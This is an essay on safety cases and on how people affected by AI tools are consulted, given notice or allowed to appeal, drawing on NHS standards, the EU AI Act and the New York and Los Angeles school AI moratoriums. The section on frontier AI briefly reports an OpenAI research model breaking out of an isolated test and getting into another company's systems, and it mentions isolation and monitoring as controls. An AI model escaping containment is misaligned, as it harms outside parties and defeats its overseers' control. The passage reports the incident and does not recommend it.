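Public concern has a more limited role. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes a consultation draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which said that proper regulation must address both individual risks and "societal concerns". But HSE's older guidance for its inspectors separated those concerns from societal risk, roughly the danger of one accident harming many people. Only societal risk belonged in the ALARP argument for a particular site. HSE took wider concerns into account when it developed the regulations. It has since replaced that guidance with *HID's approach to ALARP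 decisions*, which still follows *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

On that older approach, patients' dread of being judged by a machine would not count in the insurer's safety case, though it might persuade a regulator to restrict such machines everywhere. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* describes society as diverse groups whose concerns often conflict. Leaving such concerns to regulators makes sense because a company that weighed public alarm site by site might give the most protection to the neighbours who complained loudest. The drawback is that a concern about one tool at one insurer may never be big enough to lead to a change in regulation.

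The older guidance did protect affected people in other ways. It told inspectors to consider a hypothetical person at greatest risk, who could be outside the site, and to count any risk that a safety measure moved onto someone else. For example, a factory that stores less of a dangerous chemical may need more tanker deliveries, which moves some of the risk to people on the road. By the same reasoning, an insurer that sent patients home sooner to protect them from infections in nursing facilities would have to count the back injuries of the relatives who lift them.

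### Safety cases in the National Health Service

England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires something close to the insurer's safety case for its software. Under the standard DCB0129, a manufacturer of health software must manage the clinical risks, document them and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 places similar duties on the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Under NHS guidance, the deployer can ask for the manufacturer's clinical safety case report, which sets out the risks, the controls built into the software and any controls left to the deployer. The deployer must then make its own assessment.

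This division of work would help with a tool like the infection software. Its manufacturer might have good evidence that the alarms work for most patients, but a hospital with a sickle cell clinic would have to ask whether the alarms work for the clinic's patients too. The hospital's clinical safety officer could ask that question without consulting patients, if she thought of it.

Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance and to extend that requirement to technology suppliers. NHS England is revising the standards, and the consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS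 England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) page still lists DCB0129 as active.

Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but said the standards lacked rules for governing AI and were too weakly enforced. They also called the standards' focus on patients essential, but NHS England does not list patients among the groups that took part. Anyone could answer the consultation, though NHS England described it as "primarily a technical consultation" for people who already knew the standards. A notice from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional group, listed safety officers, suppliers and NHS digital staff among those whose views were most wanted. NHS England is therefore likely to learn much more from the review about how to write better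 hazard logs than about which hazards patients think are missing.

### Proposals that ask who gains and who bears the risk

A safety case can show that a tool does little harm without addressing whether the people harmed get anything in return. Porter, Habli and colleagues propose making that question part of the argument in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Their template for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four. Engineers, operators or regulators could use the template to justify a system or to challenge it. The paper illustrates the template with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre.

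The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument puts this ethical case at the top of a larger one. The next level covers the whole system, including the staff and the setting, and the level below that covers the AI model. The central ethical claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". To support it, those making the case must show that no group bears risk without any benefit, that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and that they can justify their trade-offs.

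The insurer's tool would fail this test even with 12 harms in 5,000 cases, because patients bear nine-tenths of the loss and get none of the saving. An ordinary safety case for the same tool could pass. To pass this test, the insurer would have to offer patients something, such as part of the saving or faster approvals.

But people can disagree about what "equitable" means. A discount of one dollar a year would technically give every patient a benefit. Habli and colleagues also allow affected people's representatives, such as regulators, to accept the trade-offs for them, so an insurer could complete the template without speaking to a patient. They acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. They describe one that translates concerns such as privacy and dignity into rules for a robot that helps people dress at home. These ethical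 arguments are still proposals, and the examples show how to build one but are not tests of whether it leads to fairer decisions.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted safety cases for another purpose. According to Habli and colleagues, most of this work is about whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, or escape its developer's control. It largely leaves out the setting in which a hospital or insurer will later use the model. A developer could therefore have an excellent safety case for a model that an insurer's staff use to end nursing care too early.

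Much of the work on AI safety cases is recent. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists 16 arguments a developer could make and rates each one for practicality, strength and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The UK AI Security Institute has since drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

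OpenAI tightened its procedures after a research model broke out of an isolated test in July 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said a framework was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection, such as isolating models during research and monitoring what they do. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

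People inside the company make most of these judgments. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all technical organisations. None of the reviewers OpenAI names is there to represent people a model might harm, including Hugging Face's staff, who experienced a failure first-hand.

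Finding suitable representatives would be harder than it is for the insurer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, which could affect almost anybody, so elected governments may be better placed than any association to speak for the people exposed. Among other things, they would need to decide what level of risk is acceptable. An online essay, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, criticizes developers' frameworks for repeatedly promising to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" without defining it.

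### Whether affected people can correct the authors' bias

Critics of safety cases argue that the people who write them gather evidence for the conclusion they want. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the fire started when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe.

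The Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes passages from the review, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". People working on it had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that their task was to assemble documents showing that the Nimrod was safe, not to look for gaps.

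Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers this a wider problem with safety cases. Hawkins summarises her objection as confirmation bias, in which authors who presume that a system is safe look for evidence that agrees and tend to ignore the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of the criticism but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection.

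Affected people could correct some of this bias, because they have less reason to want approval and see things the authors don't. The patients' association in the insurer's case asked about people who live alone, a group the insurer had not thought to check. But patients could not have told anyone that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, because most never knew it was scoring them. A Nimrod crew might have reported a fuel leak, but would probably have needed an engineer to work out that the fuel could reach a hot pipe.

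Raising more defeaters also achieves little if nobody has to resolve them. Haddon-Cave's review found that the Nimrod's contractor had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" when it finished its work. Patients' objections could easily be left open too. To prevent this, the insurer would need a rule that a serious unanswered defeater blocks approval. Someone outside the project would also have to judge the answers, because the manager who wants the tool could otherwise mark every complaint as resolved.

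Affected people can have confirmation bias too. A man who believes software cheated his father out of care may read every later denial as proof. The outside reviewer should therefore ask what evidence would disprove each objection and each claim.

No direct test supports adding affected people's defeaters to safety cases, and the evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. Habli and colleagues report that critics complain of a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, and say that organisations adopt them because they look sensible. Researchers could test the addition by giving several teams the same draft case with ten planted flaws and having half of the teams also hear from patients. If the teams that heard from patients found no more flaws than the others, the insurer would do better to pay for a second engineer.

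### What it costs to hear them

Listening to objections takes time. At the pilot's harm rate of 0.24%, the insurer's tool produces a net gain of $16 a case, or $1.6 million a year, so a two-month delay would cost about $270,000. Delaying a tool like the hospital's infection software would also lead to preventable deaths.

Many objections will also turn out to be unfounded. Suppose patients raise 60 objections and an analyst paid $1,000 a day spends two days on each. That costs $120,000, or $20,000 per sound objection if six are sound. The one about patients who live alone would repay the $120,000 many times over, because the exemption it led to is worth a net $1.4 million a year. But another tool might have no such flaw. Hawkins advises authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the case, which saves time. However, an insurer could discard the most awkward objections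 along with the trivial ones, so the outside reviewer should do the sorting.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because patients can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, and a full safety case may contain other patients' medical records or a supplier's trade secrets. A case for a frontier model may also include details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's arrangements for its outside assessors include a secure place to work on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and agreed rules for publication. A patients' association could appoint its own expert on similar terms, but its members would have to trust someone who can't tell them everything she has read.

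The arguments can also be very technical. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that even developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review safety cases, so a retired bus driver recovering from a broken hip can hardly be expected to check a diagram of 200 linked claims. He can say what went wrong after he came home, and an engineer can work out which claim that puts in doubt. She should then read her version back to him, because she could easily have recorded a night he spent on the bathroom floor as a "discharge timing issue".

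## Consultation, veto and appeal in practice

An insurer could let patients challenge its safety case, but usually nothing requires it to. Affected people who want to influence a deployer have to rely mostly on employment law, data protection law and the rules of public bodies. Depending on the country and setting, these give people anything from a notice to something close to a veto.

| Means | Who can use it | When | What the deployer must then do |
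|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Workers and others the system will affect | Usually before use | Inform them, though it can ignore their objections |
| Consultation | The people affected, or their representatives | Before the decision | Hear them, and sometimes give reasons for disagreeing |
| A seat on the deciding body | Elected or appointed representatives | At the vote | Follow the majority, which may outvote them |
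| Veto | A body with a legal right to refuse | Before use | Reach an agreement or drop the plan |
| Appeal | The person a decision affects | Afterwards | Explain or review that decision |

### Notice

The EU's AI Act will require notice of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under *Article 26*, deployers must tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them. Employers must also notify affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, but they don't have to ask for the workers' views.

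These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them days beforehand (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A company that starts using hiring software in November 2027 might therefore never have to notify applicants under the Act if the software's design doesn't change significantly. The company's own staff have more protection, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that the Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place.

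The United States has no general federal law requiring notice of AI decisions, so people's rights depend on where they live. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions about people. Those people will usually be able to opt out or appeal to a human. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but some may not last because of these challenges.

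Notice is a weak right, but stronger rights depend on it, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't ask for an explanation. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants about certain automated hiring tools and to publish audits of them for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell how many employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they use.

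### Consultation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will miss appointments would probably need one. The hospital must seek patients' views "where appropriate", so it can consult nobody if it has a defensible reason. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, it should record its reasons if it doesn't ask patients, or if it asks and then goes against their answers.

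From December 2027, the AI Act will also require some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator. The Act's preamble encourages them to involve affected groups, but its binding articles don't require it. Under the amended text from the Council of the EU, a deployer can reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but may repeat any omissions.

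People who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive. A platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes automated monitoring or decision-making. If it has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay for an expert to advise those representatives. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

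In an April 2025 memo, the White House told US federal agencies to seek feedback, where appropriate, from users and the public on "high-impact" AI. The memo doesn't apply to private employers, insurers or school districts.

### Seats and vetoes

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that German firms with workers' representatives on their supervisory boards invested more than firms without them and paid similar wages, although managers sometimes fear that workers with a vote will block new technology. They compared smaller stock companies founded just before and just after the cut-off date in a 1994 reform. The older companies still had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats, as many German companies have long done, and the newer ones didn't. Workers can't block decisions with a third of the seats, so the study doesn't show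 what they would do with a veto.

German works councils come closer to having a veto. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer then needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance, and courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore stop an employer from acting alone, but it can't refuse forever. When a council has to assess AI, it may call in an expert at the employer's cost.

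If a call centre in Germany wants to use software that scores every call, its works council could insist that managers see only team averages, or that nobody loses a bonus over a score. *Negotiating Limits on Algorithmic Management in Digitalised Services* (Virginia Doellgast and colleagues, 2023) describes German and Norwegian call centres where workers' representatives won limits of this kind. Both countries have strong unions, so representatives with less support might have accepted weaker limits. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so that use is not open to negotiation.

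A works council's power has limits. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there and so wasn't monitoring them. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. Customers and most job applicants can't vote in works council elections, even though the principle that everyone affected should have a say would include them.

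American employers with a unionised workforce must bargain over many changes to working conditions, but they can usually make those changes once talks reach a genuine deadlock. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

### Appeal

An appeal usually comes after the harm. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people have a right to have a deployer explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't require the deployer to change it.

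According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, this right applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendment didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then. People can already complain to regulators, and DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches.

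If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, the GDPR generally lets that person demand a human review and contest the result, as well as get an explanation. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A deployer therefore can't escape the rule just by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. White & Case reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

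The Platform Work Directive allows only a human to suspend or close a courier's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks, which is still a long wait for someone who lives on weekly earnings.

Appeals help only the people who make them. When a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to cover skilled nursing care, most patients don't appeal, although such appeals nearly always succeed. A successful appeal may also leave the system unchanged. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began in 2015, used averaged income data to calculate debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that such a debt had no legal basis. The government neither challenged the ruling nor stopped the scheme, which continued until a court case in late 2019. Robodebt used simple automation rather than AI, but an insurer could do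 the same by covering care for everyone who appeals and leaving its software unchanged.

### New York City's schools

New York City's school system is the largest in the United States, with about 900,000 students. Parents have no formal veto over the software it uses, but in 2026 they got much of what they wanted.

New York City had already changed its position on AI in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January and was ready to embrace it by May (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). On 24 March 2026, the city released guidance that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. It recommended AI for tasks such as brainstorming and scheduling, and prohibited it for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour (New York City Public Schools, 2026). Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to teachers. Families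 and staff had 45 days to comment.

Accounts differ on how much say parents had before that. The city's announcement lists several groups that helped and quotes a parent representative who was pleased with the partnership. Leonie Haimson, a campaigner who sat on the city's AI working group, said its members were promised a say in the guidance several times and then denied it. Her testimony appears in NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026). If she is right, sitting on the advisory group gave members very little influence over the guidance.

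New York City's Panel for Educational Policy, a board that includes parents, votes on the school system's contracts. Its two student members can speak but not vote. More than 100 people testified at its almost seven-hour meeting in late April, and most opposed any AI in classrooms. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* reports that the city had already withdrawn a plan for an AI-focused high school. The panel then rejected one of three educational technology contracts, for software aimed at children from preschool to second grade, but approved a $500,000 contract with the test-preparation company Kaplan despite complaints about a data breach. The panel's chair said that under previous administrations everyone had assumed it would approve whatever officials proposed.

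The city had received more than 6,000 comments by the 8 May deadline, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). Samuels, who runs the school system, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". He had thought families were afraid of the technology, but came to see that they were angry and didn't trust schools or technology companies to protect their children. He might have expected this from the gap between parents and district leaders in RAND's national survey.

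Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, had more than 3,000 signatures by then. On 9 June, members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause. Their letter, published as Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), cites the petition but doesn't specify how long the pause should last. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the council's 51 members signed. One of them was Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee and had welcomed the guidance in March.

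Officials then delayed the final guidance, and in July Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until the guidance was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026). On 2 September, the city announced a one-year moratorium covering nearly 600,000 students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

| | March guidance | What campaigners wanted | September policy |
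|---|---|---|---|
| Students up to eighth grade | Mostly left to teachers | A pause | No generative AI, with exceptions |
| High school students | Mostly left to teachers | A pause | Pilots for up to 50,000, and some career courses |
| Length | Not applicable | Two years | One year |
| Staff | May plan lessons with AI but not grade | Tighter limits | May plan lessons with AI but not grade |
| Say in the next policy | 45 days to comment | A democratic process with parents, teachers and students | An advisory coalition, reporting in April 2027 |

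The exceptions cover assistive technology for students with disabilities, tools for students learning English, and career programmes such as computer science. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. Officials also said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but didn't name the programs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

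Hidalgo (2026) writes that "Parents forced this" in *NYC's DOE AI Ban*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. The evidence mostly supports him. The policy moved in the direction the comments asked for, and New York City Public Schools says it reflects that feedback. But a majority of the City Council was pushing the same way, and there was a wider backlash against AI in schools, so nobody can say how much the comments achieved alone. Hidalgo also writes that the March guidance restricted nothing, but that is unfair because the guidance already banned AI grading.

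In Fortune (2026), the advocacy group Fairplay called the policy a step in the right direction that still "raises serious concerns". The coalition behind the petition told K-12 Dive that the pilots offer no clear way to opt in or out and treat students as "guinea pigs".

The city may also learn little from the pilots. Students will use the five tools for between 15 minutes and one class period a week. At 15 minutes a week, a student who started in September would have spent about seven hours with a tool by April, when the advisory coalition reports. High schools apply to take part, so the most enthusiastic may be over-represented, and officials admit that they have little data on how much schools were already using AI. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools it picks with the rest.

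### Los Angeles, and the case against the pauses

On the same day, the Los Angeles school district announced that it had blocked generative AI on school devices for all its roughly 378,000 students. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Officials announced the block at the first meeting of a committee the school board had set up to recommend an AI policy. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that board members were surprised, and that parents who had come to demand a pause rewrote their speeches at the podium to say thank you.

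New York adopted a partial ban after months of public argument, while Los Angeles imposed a broader one before its committee had discussed anything. Parents had campaigned in both cities. The Los Angeles committee will still make recommendations by the end of the school year, K-12 Dive reports, but its members now have to decide whether to lift a ban they didn't help choose.

Organised parents may not represent all parents. New York received about 2,500 comments from parents, or one for every 360 students, and people who are content with a policy seldom write in. Others may lack the time to comment or feel unqualified. In a survey reported by Education Week, 40% of parents said they knew enough about AI and wanted to be involved in their school's policy, while another 39% wanted to be involved but needed more information. A city could reach more of them by polling a random sample of families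 in their own languages.

Julia Nasef, a student member of New York's panel, told the April meeting that many of her classmates find AI helpful for understanding maths and science when they use it "intentionally", and she asked for clear guidelines. The New York Daily News (2026) reports that dozens of students and parents turned out to argue for and against a planned AI-focused high school before the city dropped the plan.

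Students may also lose something useful. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exceptions address much of that concern, but they don't help a struggling reader who has no disability, already speaks English and was benefiting from one of the discontinued programs. The Los Angeles block also applies mainly to school devices, so it mostly affects students who don't have a laptop of their own to use chatbots for homework.

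A ban on students' use of AI doesn't remove it from their lessons if teachers can still use it. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* points to this contrast in its title. One of the first trials of teachers' use of AI found that it can undermine students' learning, so leaving teachers out of the ban may turn out to be the more important gap.

A one-year pause on AI for young children is easier to defend than a long one for teenagers. The trials that found benefits from AI tutoring mostly involved older students, and a district can easily reverse a short pause. In Chicago, some school board candidates have backed a three-year moratorium, which would keep AI from a student for most of high school.

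### Whether participation changes decisions

Most evidence on participation measures how people feel about it. For example, the OECD's *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (2023) found that workers whose employers had consulted them fared better with AI, based on what 5,334 workers in seven countries reported about their own jobs.

Deliberation can reveal preferences that officials wouldn't have guessed. For *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors heard from experts, then chose between imaginary AI systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, and another was more accurate than an expert but explained nothing. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys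 to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and dealing with minor offenders.

A regulator that required a full explanation of every medical AI system, even if that made the systems less accurate, would therefore go against what these jurors wanted. Britain's data protection regulator, which helped commission the juries, drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. But the 36 jurors were too few to represent a country, and they weren't stroke patients or rejected applicants.

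In Pittsburgh, people affected by an algorithm helped to build it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) describes the project at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each made a model of how they would allocate donations, weighing factors such as distance and local poverty. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and awards points by rank. A dispatcher receives a list of the recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

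When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers drive further. In this simulation, participation changed who would get the food. Everyone involved wanted to feed people, which made agreement far easier than it would be between an insurer and its patients.

Participation often changes little. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that informing and consulting people are forms of "tokenism" if nothing ensures that their views count. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects asked people about limited aspects of a system and rarely shared power over whether to build it or what it was for.

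Token consultation can make a procedure seem fairer to the people consulted. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to complete a task to a set target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

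*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Benjamin Olken, 2010) describes a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages, selected at random, chose development projects by direct vote, and the others chose them at meetings that local leaders usually dominated. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied, although they mostly ended up with the same kinds of project.

A hospital that surveys patients after a consultation could therefore find them happy with a process that changed nothing. It would learn more by publishing its plan before the consultation and comparing that plan with the final decision. In New York, anyone can compare the March guidance with the September policy and see that the rules for students changed, while those for teachers barely did.
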